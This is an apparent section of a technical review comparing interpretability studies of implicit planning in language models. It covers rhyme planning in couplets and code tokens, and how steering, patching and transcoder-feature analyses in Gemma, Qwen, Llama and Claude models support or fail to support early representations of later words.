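Using a sparse autoencoder on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues found a feature that responds to words rhyming with "night". In couplets with that rhyme, the feature was active on the last word of the first line and at the line break that followed, but not at the line break after the second line. They confirmed this pattern in a sample of 100 couplets.

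The second line break serves as a control because it also follows a word that rhymes with "night". The feature was not active there, as it should have been if it merely echoed the previous word. The model seems to carry the sound onto a line break only when another rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama-3.1-8B showed no such response at line breaks. Maar and colleagues do not report whether the Gemma feature is active in the middle of the second line or at the emission step, so their result links the planning position to the representation used for reading a rhyme, but not to the one used for producing it.

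Nainani and colleagues searched the smaller Gemma-2-2B with two formal criteria, also using features from sparse autoencoders:

- **Future-token encoding:** multiplying the feature's decoder vector by the unembedding matrix places the future token among the highest-scoring tokens (the top ten in their examples).
- **Precursor influence:** subtracting a multiple of the decoder vector at an earlier position changes the next token and at least one token between it and the future token, and removes the future token from the output.

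A feature that meets both criteria counts as planning. One that promotes the future token but affects it only at the step where the model produces it counts as improvisation. When Gemma-2-2B ended its carrot couplet on "habit", the features promoting that word affected it only at the final position. The circuit at that position combined features for sounds with features for compulsion, which respond to phrases such as "had to grab".

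The same model did show signs of planning when it wrote code. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 short Python problems that the instruction-tuned version solved. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the rest neither label. One problem requires sorting a list of pairs by the second item, which Python calls item 1. Just before the model wrote the comma after the list's name, a feature was already promoting the "1" that the model would need eight tokens later. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead, without specifying what to sort by.

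Another of their cases, in which the model had to compute a tetrahedral number using a formula that contains $(n+2)$, is less convincing. Nainani and colleagues trace the plan for "2" back to a first-layer feature at the word "find" (token 18). In the benchmark's usual wording, "find" comes before "tetrahedral", so the model would not yet have received the word that identifies the formula. A feature there cannot be a plan for this formula, even if suppressing it changes the answer. More likely, suppressing it disrupts how the model processes the task. Precursor influence can therefore pick out features that affect the answer for reasons other than planning.

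Without instruction tuning, the model solved all 11 improvisation problems but only seven of the 13 planning problems. Nainani and colleagues found that it still planned in many of these cases, sometimes towards a wrong token. They conclude that instruction tuning refines planning instead of creating it. This result is tentative because there were so few problems and the tuned model had already solved all of them.

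### Persistence, retrieval or late reactivation?

| Case | Features at the early position | In between | At the emission step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, carrot couplet | "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break | Planned-word features inactive | *say "rabbit"* |
| Larger Qwen-3 models, most couplets | Rhyme sound, at the end of the first line | Little sign of the sound until late in the line | Similar sound features, which promote a rhyming word |
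| Qwen-3-14B, "an accountant" | "accountant", at "is" | No positions in between | Outside the graph |
| Gemma-2-9B, rhymes with "night" | Rhyme sound, at the last word and the line break | Not reported | Not reported |
| Gemma-2-2B, carrot couplet | No planning features found | No planning features found | Features promoting "habit" |
| Gemma-2-2B, Python problems | Features promoting the future token | Not reported | Not reported |

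Claude's couplet looks like retrieval with a change of code. If so, a temporal generalization matrix for the rhyme word would have high scores on the diagonal at the line break and at the step that produces the word, but decoders would transfer poorly between the two. The Qwen-3 couplets look like late reactivation. A decoder for the rhyme sound, trained at the end of the first line, should fail early in the second line and succeed again over the line's last few positions. Attention retrieves the earlier information in both models, but in Qwen-3 it seems to restore a similar code several words before the rhyme.

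Neither account rules out a weaker representation in the middle of the line. Hanna and Ameisen's graphs start from the final word and keep the features with the most influence on it. A feature that represents a sound could be active earlier in the line but be missing from the graph because it had little influence on the rhyme.

The graphs also cannot fully distinguish direct retrieval from a relay. Kamath and colleagues explain that a link between two features can combine the effects of several attention heads, including chains in which one head reads what another has written. A link from the line break to "starving" could therefore pass through a position in between without involving any feature there. In the Claude experiment, steering at the positions in between had no effect, which makes a relay of the "rabbit" feature itself less likely, but a relay in some other representation remains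 possible.

Some of the difference between the models may come from the transcoders used to study them. In Claude's transcoder, a feature can write to every later layer, while in the Qwen-3 transcoders it writes only to its own. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that the cross-layer type can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of single steps that gives the same output. It also presents preliminary evidence that the two types can suggest very different circuits for the same behaviour in real language models. Claude's short path from "rabbit" to *say "rabbit"* might therefore leave out steps that a per-layer transcoder would show.

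### What a search for output words can miss

Nainani and colleagues' first criterion can miss a plan if the model represents the planned token differently from a token it is about to output, and Jacopin's search has the same bias. Both test a feature's decoder vector. But whether two positions represent the token in the same way depends on what the residual stream contains at each position, and the encoder vector is the better guide to those contents.

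Passing the criterion does not establish a shared code either. Gemma-2-2B has a stream of 2,304 numbers and a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. If the rows of the unembedding matrix had equal lengths and pointed in random directions, a token would need a cosine similarity of only about 0.08 with the decoder vector to reach the top ten:

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{10}{256{,}000}\right)}{\sqrt{2304}} \approx \frac{3.95}{48} \approx 0.08.$$

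This corresponds to an angle of about 85°. In the earlier example of a rotating code, a decoder transferred across that angle would have an AUC of about 0.55. Real unembedding rows are not random, so the true threshold will differ, but a token can rank in the top ten with very little overlap. Nainani and colleagues found features that met both criteria even though only one of each feature's top ten tokens was a future token and the others seemed unrelated to the task.

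Hanna and Ameisen use a broader rule for the article task. They accept a feature if it promotes the planned word or if that word appears in at least five of the ten texts that activate the feature most. With this rule, they can find plans in an input code as well as an output code, but only through features linked to the word itself.

Searching only for features of the exact planned word can be too narrow, as Hanna and Ameisen's Spanish experiment shows. The model has to complete a description of an eight-tentacled sea animal with "el pulpo" ("the octopus"), choosing the right article before the noun. The planning features they found responded to the English word, so a search for "pulpo" alone would have missed them. They therefore accepted features for the word in either language, but still found few. Changing these features had little effect on the article, perhaps because Qwen-3 is weaker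 in Spanish than in English or Chinese.

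## Steering and patching: does the earlier representation drive the later word?

A circuit study needs a transcoder or autoencoder for every model, but researchers can intervene directly on the residual stream of any open model. Activation patching replaces the stream at one position with the stream from a run on another prompt. Steering adds a vector to the stream. If the rhyme at the end of the line then changes predictably, the model must use information at that position.

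Three studies from 2026 intervened on models writing rhyming poems and reached conclusions that seem to conflict, mostly because they concern different positions in the poem. Interventions on the cue word, the last word of the first line, change the rhyme in nearly every model, while interventions on the line break change it in only a few. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "a universal mechanism". Ma and Rui found that only one of their 14 models uses what it stores at the line break, and Jacopin found no planned rhyme at the line break in any of the small models he tested.

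### Steering 23 models

Maar and colleagues tested models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma2, Gemma3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. They collected first lines for ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ing" or "-ight", and averaged the stream over 85 lines per family. To steer from "-ing" to "-ight", they added

$$v = 1.5\left(\bar h_{\text{-ight}} - \bar h_{\text{-ing}}\right)$$

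at one position and layer, then sampled 50 second lines for each of 20 new first lines. For each model, they report the layer and position with the largest effect.

Steering at the cue word worked in every model. Most models ended the line with the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed, and only the models that were worst at rhyming fell well short of their normal rate. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

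The vector also changed words before the rhyme, as steering did in the larger Qwen-3 models that Hanna and Ameisen tested. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards "-ight" it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To test whether such wording prepares for the rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word and asked the model to finish the fragment. Every model still chose a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance, and when the line had been written under steering, it chose a word from the new family almost as often.

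A shared topic could explain part of this. First lines that end in "night" tend to be about darkness, and a second line about darkness makes "light" more likely even without a need to rhyme. The comparison between steered and unsteered lines is less affected by topic because both follow the same first line, but the steering vector may still encode some of the topic of the lines used to compute it.

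Maar and colleagues ran a second test with questions whose likely answers take different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart". Steering near the question mark changed the answer in all 23 models, and shifted the choice between "a" and "an" in the right direction. But the article comes only a few tokens after the steered position, and a vector computed from "an" questions and "a" questions may make one article more likely directly, rather than through the planned answer.

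A smaller experiment on Gemma3 27B addresses this problem. The model normally answers "Now there are 3" when asked how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost. Steering towards an answer of 1 made it write "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When the researchers typed "is" themselves, the model never continued with "1", so the verb alone does not explain the wrong number. Steering worked unusually well on this example. Across all the test questions, it produced the target number in at most 9% of cases on average.

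### Changing the cue or changing a plan

Intervening at the cue word can change the later rhyme word even if the model has no plan. Suppose a model improvises by attending to "grab it" when it reaches the end of the second line. If a researcher makes the stream at "it" resemble the stream after "fright", the line must now rhyme with "fright", and the model will favor a word like "night". Earlier words in the line may change too, because the model can attend to the altered cue at every step.

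Patching the cue in an early layer is close to editing the text, so any model that can rhyme should rhyme with the new cue. In one of Ma and Rui's examples, the first line ends in "dark". They replaced the state at that word after the first layer with the state from a line ending in "night", and the model finished its second line with "a strange and eerie light".

*I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (2025) describes a mechanism in Llama 3.2 that could support improvisation. One attention head carries information about a word's sound to the position where the model must produce a rhyme. When the researchers disabled this head and two others with nearly identical attention patterns, the model produced no correct rhymes. When they left any one of the three intact, the model could still rhyme.

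The word "universal" therefore depends on a broad definition of forward planning. Maar and colleagues count any early representation that encodes properties of a later goal word, and the sound it shares with the cue is one such property. Nainani and colleagues are stricter. They leave a case unclassified if the future token already appears in the prompt, since the model may be attending to the earlier copy. The same reasoning applies to rhyme, because the required sound is always in the prompt.

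Interventions at the line break can separate the possibilities:

| What the researcher changes | Model improvises from the cue | Model uses a sound stored at the line break | Model uses a word stored at the line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cue word, in an early layer | New rhyme | New rhyme | New rhyme |
| The line break, towards another rhyme family | No effect | New rhyme | New rhyme |
| The line break, towards another word in the same family | No effect | No effect | New word |

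Maar and colleagues tried the last of these with "night" and "light". They computed vectors at the line break, using only first lines that led to one of the two words at least 80% of the time. This left a handful of lines for each word. They then steered the continuation of a line ending in "tight". The probability of a word changed by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B, less than for whole families. The larger effect is some evidence of a word-level plan in Gemma3 27B, but the first lines were written to suggest a particular word, so the vectors may also have encoded the lines' topics.

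### The line break in Gemma-3-27B

Ma and Rui's experiments allow a direct comparison between the information a probe can decode and the information a model uses. They trained their probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on another 200. The rhyme word came, on average, about eight tokens after the line break.

In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break clearly outperformed probes at the first token of the second line. The gap between them grew from 0.11 in Gemma-3 with 1 billion parameters to 0.38 in Gemma-3 with 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, the gap was not distinguishable from zero. Ma and Rui report each model's gap at the layer where it was widest, so the smaller gaps in particular may be overestimates.

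For patching, they used five pairs of prompts that differ only in the cue word, such as "fright" and "fear". Each prompt included the beginning of the second line. They patched one position at a time and counted how often the line ended in a rhyme for the other prompt's cue word. The table gives the results for six of the models, with the state replaced in every layer.

| Model | Redirected by patching the cue word | Redirected by patching the line break |
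|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Replacing the information about the rhyme at the line break has a clear effect only in Gemma-3-27B. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe can read that information there, but replacing it hardly affects the line.

In Gemma-3-27B, patching the cue works in the early layers and stops working around layer 30, just as patching the line break begins to work. Patching the line break has its greatest effect at layer 33, where it redirects 63% of lines. The steering results fit this pattern, with success rates of 85% to 95% at the line break in layers 30 to 40.

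Ma and Rui traced this handoff to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. At the line break, three of them attend almost exclusively to the cue word. To isolate the heads' contribution, the researchers ran the original prompt with only the cue's state replaced and recorded the heads' outputs at the line break. They then inserted those outputs into an otherwise normal run. This redirected 57% of lines, which was about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole line-break state at layer 33. Patching single heads or random sets of heads had no measurable effect.

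Identifying the five heads shows how information about the rhyme reaches the line break, but not what form it takes. The line break might hold only the sound of "fright", or later layers might already have used that sound to choose "night". Ma and Rui counted any word with the right rhyme as a success, so their results fit either a stored sound or a stored word. Either would count as use of an early representation, but only a stored word would mean that the model had settled on a particular word, such as "rabbit", in advance.

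A failed patch at the line break is also inconclusive, because the original cue remains in the text and conflicts with the patch. A model that normally relies on the cue could ignore the patch even if it would use the line break when the cue was unavailable. Maar and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in Gemma3 27B, which still rhymed well when they blocked attention to either the cue or the line break, but not when they blocked both. Repeating Ma and Rui's patch in Qwen3-32B while preventing the second line from attending to the cue would show whether that model can use the line break as a backup.

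Ma and Rui also patched single positions just after the line break, in all layers at once, and never redirected a rhyme. This suggests that the rhyme does not depend on any one of those positions alone. The representation could still persist, because if every word in the line carried the same code, replacing it at one position would leave copies at the others. A stronger test would patch all the positions between the line break and the emission step together.

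### A word that comes out too soon

Jacopin studied Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3 1.7B using public cross-layer transcoders. He selected features whose decoder vectors promote rhyming words. He then suppressed the features for the natural rhyme and injected one for a different word, one position at a time.

The first experiment measured the probability of the injected word as the next token after a four-line poem that stopped just before its final word. In Gemma 2 2B, intervening at the final position raised the probability of "around" from about 5 in 100 million to 0.48, while intervening at the line breaks had no effect. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) originally presented a similar result as a replication of the planning site in Claude. Jacopin corrected this in July 2026 because the effective position was the last token before the rhyme,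 not the line break.

The final position has an advantage in any such test because a vector added there acts directly on the next token, while a vector added earlier has to pass through attention. When Jacopin injected random features instead, the feature's own top word also gained the most probability at the final position in all ten draws in Gemma and nine of ten in Llama. But the random features did not reproduce the size of the original effect. None in Gemma raised its own word's probability above 4 in a million.

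A peak at the final position is therefore weak evidence that the model selects the word there. The same bias makes Lindsey and colleagues' result for Claude more striking, because their intervention worked only at the line break, several words before the rhyme.

In his second experiment, Jacopin ended the prompt at the line break after the third line, steered there, and had the model write the whole next line. With one Gemma 2 2B transcoder, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples with steering and in none without it. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about," which begins with the injected word but still ends with a word that fits the poem's rhyme.

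Among lines that did not contain the injected word, steering reduced the number with its rhyme from 17 to zero. Across all lines, the number rose from 21 to 38, but this measure also counts a line that repeats "around" at the end as a success.

This result is expected, because Jacopin chose the features for promoting words as output, and the next output at the line break is the first word of the line. His experiment is good evidence that these feature directions do not act as plans in small models. It is much weaker evidence about plans encoded in other ways, as he acknowledges, so he followed it with a test that needs no features.

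One experiment used pairs of Gemma 2 2B prompts that differed only in the last word of the third line. It replaced one prompt's state at the line break, in every layer, with the other prompt's state, and the model then wrote the fourth line. The other prompt's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines with the patch and 4 without it, a difference that was not significant ($p = 0.12$). The model produced the original prompt's rhyme about equally often, in 384 lines with the patch and 357 without it.

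The two line-break states differed, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.925. Jacopin infers from this that the patch carried little information, but the similarity may be misleading. In the earlier example, two states with a large shared component had a cosine similarity of 0.92 even though their word-specific parts were orthogonal. The line break may therefore hold quite distinct information about the two cues, though the model doesn't seem to use it for the rhyme.

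This null result would be stronger with a positive control. Jacopin checked that patching a prompt with its own state changed nothing, and that a donor with the same rhyme had no significant effect. He did not patch the cue word itself. Doing so would have shown how many rhymes the method could change in a model that rhymed on only 28% of these lines.

### How far the results can be trusted

The number of prompts limits all of these studies more than the number of samples does. Ma and Rui's estimate for Gemma-3-27B rests on five pairs, with success rates from 40% to 90%. The effect is large enough that there is little doubt it exists, but its typical size is uncertain.

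Jacopin's 1,260 lines come from seven pairings of prompts, some of which may use the same two prompts in opposite directions. His significance test treats the lines as independent, so its precision is overstated. If all seven pairings were independent and none showed an effect, the 95% upper limit on the share of poems with an effect would still be

$$1 - 0.05^{1/7} \approx 35\%.$$

A model that planned in only a minority of poems could pass unnoticed.

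Steering strength makes comparisons between models difficult. Maar and colleagues multiplied every vector by 1.5, but Jacopin measured vectors computed in the same way and found lengths of 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B. He argues that the models therefore received very different perturbations. This is a fair concern, but the comparison should use each vector's length relative to the activation it changes, because activations may also differ in size between models.

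Steering strength also affects comparisons between positions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) measured how strongly a Gemma model could be steered before most of its outputs became incoherent. The limit was 50 for steering only the last prompt token, but 5 for steering every prompt token. A single strength may therefore be too weak for one intervention and destructive for another. Jacopin avoided this problem in his position sweeps by trying eight strengths, and none made steering at the line break effective.

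The choice of layer can matter just as much. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, revisited the carrot couplet with two Claude models. They trained one network to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. At the line break, the description for Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then steered the model along the difference between the activations reconstructed from the original and edited versions.

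Adding the vector worked about half the time, producing lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The first line still ended in "grab it", which doesn't rhyme with "mouse", so the model was not simply following the cue in the text. However, the vector had to be at least half as long as the activation to eliminate "rabbit", and some of the resulting lines were odd. The edit also changed both the rhyme and the topic, so it does not isolate a plan for one word.

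Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same procedure consistently produced "mouse" when applied at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning mechanism. It may therefore have failed in Opus because the layer was wrong or the reconstruction was imperfect. Neither problem can explain Jacopin's null result, because he copied real activations into every layer.

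Scale explains only part of the pattern. Jacopin's results agree with Ma and Rui's for small models, including Gemma-3-1B and 4B, where the line break had almost no effect. But the line break was also ineffective in Llama-3.1-70B, which is larger than any model of publicly known size that has shown an effect there. Maar and colleagues found an effect in Gemma2 9B, while Ma and Rui found none in the larger Gemma-3-12B. Differences in architecture or training must matter too, though no study has identified which ones.

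### What interventions add to a transfer matrix

A temporal generalization matrix tests whether a decoder finds the same information at two positions, but not whether the model reads the decoder's direction. Suppose the line break encodes the future word along two axes, each with means of +1 and −1 and noise of standard deviation 1. Later attention heads read only the first axis. A decoder that uses both axes has an AUC of $\Phi(2) = 0.98$.

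Reversing the signal on the second axis lowers the decoder's score to 0.50 because the two axes cancel, but the model writes the same word as before. Reversing the first axis instead has the same effect on the score but changes the word. An intervention can therefore distinguish two axes that look the same in the matrix.

The interventions so far have the opposite limitation. They show whether a position matters, but each patch replaces everything at that position with activations from the same position in another run. If Gemma-3-27B used the line break, patching there would succeed even if the model represented the rhyme in a code unrelated to the one at the emission step.

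One experiment by Maar and colleagues comes closer to testing for a shared code. They steered Gemma2 9B at the line break with the difference between two sparse autoencoder features, one for words that rhyme with "night" and one for words that rhyme with "deep". For a first line ending in "weep", the model produced the "night" rhyme in 832 of 1,000 samples. The "night" feature is active when the model reads a rhyming word, so a direction linked to the input code can also control a future rhyme. But the experiment used a single prompt, and the feature is also active at the line break itself. The result does not show that the model uses the same direction when it produces the word.

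### Steering one step with a vector from another

A direct test would compute a steering vector at the emission step and add it at the line break, then do the reverse. Take "rabbit" and "habit" again. At the line break (position 0) and the emission step (position 6), the vectors at a given layer are

$$v_0 = \bar h_0^{\text{rabbit}} - \bar h_0^{\text{habit}}, \qquad v_6 = \bar h_6^{\text{rabbit}} - \bar h_6^{\text{habit}}.$$

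As with the decoders, $v_0$ should come from couplets with matched topics, and $v_6$ from ordinary sentences in which one of the words comes next. Each vector then goes to both positions:

| Vector | Added at the line break | Added at the emission step |
|---|---|---|
| $v_0$, from the line break | Confirms that the model uses the early code | Tests whether the early code can produce the word directly |
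| $v_6$, from the emission step | Tests whether the output code can act as a plan | Confirms that the vector promotes the word |

The two confirming cells must show an effect before the others can be interpreted. If $v_0$ has no effect at the line break, the failure of $v_6$ there is uninformative. Jacopin's steering results are hard to treat as a test of sharing for this reason, because he added output directions at the line break in models where no intervention there has been shown to control the rhyme. Gemma-3-27B and Gemma2 9B are better candidates for this test.

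Word-level steering was weak even in these models, so a first version could compare rhyme families, such as the families of "night" and "rain". The emission-step vectors should then come from prose that contains no earlier word with either sound. Otherwise, $v_6$ might work at the line break only because it encodes the sound of a cue.

The main practical problem, seen in Jacopin's 703 lines, is that $v_6$ can make the model write "rabbit" immediately, in which case we learn nothing about a later rhyme. The researcher can prevent this by supplying the first words of the second line, as Ma and Rui did. The vector still changes what later positions read from the line break, but it can no longer determine the word right after it. A line should count as a success only if it ends with the target word and doesn't contain it earlier.

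Success at one strength would not establish that the codes match, because a longer vector can compensate for poor overlap. Suppose that the model responds to a single direction at the line break and that $v_0$ points along it. If $v_6$ has the same length but lies at an angle $\theta$, only a fraction $\cos\theta$ of it has any effect. To match $v_0$, the researcher would have to multiply its length by

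$$\frac{1}{\cos\theta}.$$

| Angle between the codes | Extra strength needed | AUC of a transferred decoder in the earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 times | 0.92 |
| 60° | 2 times | 0.76 |
| 80° | 5.8 times | 0.60 |
| 90° | No strength is enough | 0.50 |

The useful measurement is therefore the ratio of the strengths at which the two vectors change the rhyme equally often. Real models are not linear over such large changes, and at high strengths the text may become incoherent before the rhyme changes. The researcher should record how often this happens and compare each vector with random vectors of the same length at the same position. Comparing raw effects between positions would repeat the problem Jacopin identified, since almost any vector influences the next word more at the emission step.

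The reverse test, adding $v_0$ at the emission step, may fail even if the model relies on the plan, because attention may have to convert the earlier representation before it can influence the output. This could be checked in Gemma2 9B, where Maar and colleagues found that two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, account for 59% to 93% of the effect of steering at the line break in four example couplets. The feed-forward networks in layers 30 to 39 then turn what these heads retrieve into specific words.

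A researcher could multiply $v_0$ by each head's fixed matrix $W_{OV}$ and add the result, $W_{OV}v_0$, to the stream at the emission step just after that head's layer. If the converted vector produces the planned rhyme but adding $v_0$ there does not, the model re-encodes the plan as it retrieves it. If $v_0$ works unconverted in the same layers, and at a similar strength to $v_6$, the two steps share a code that the model can use.
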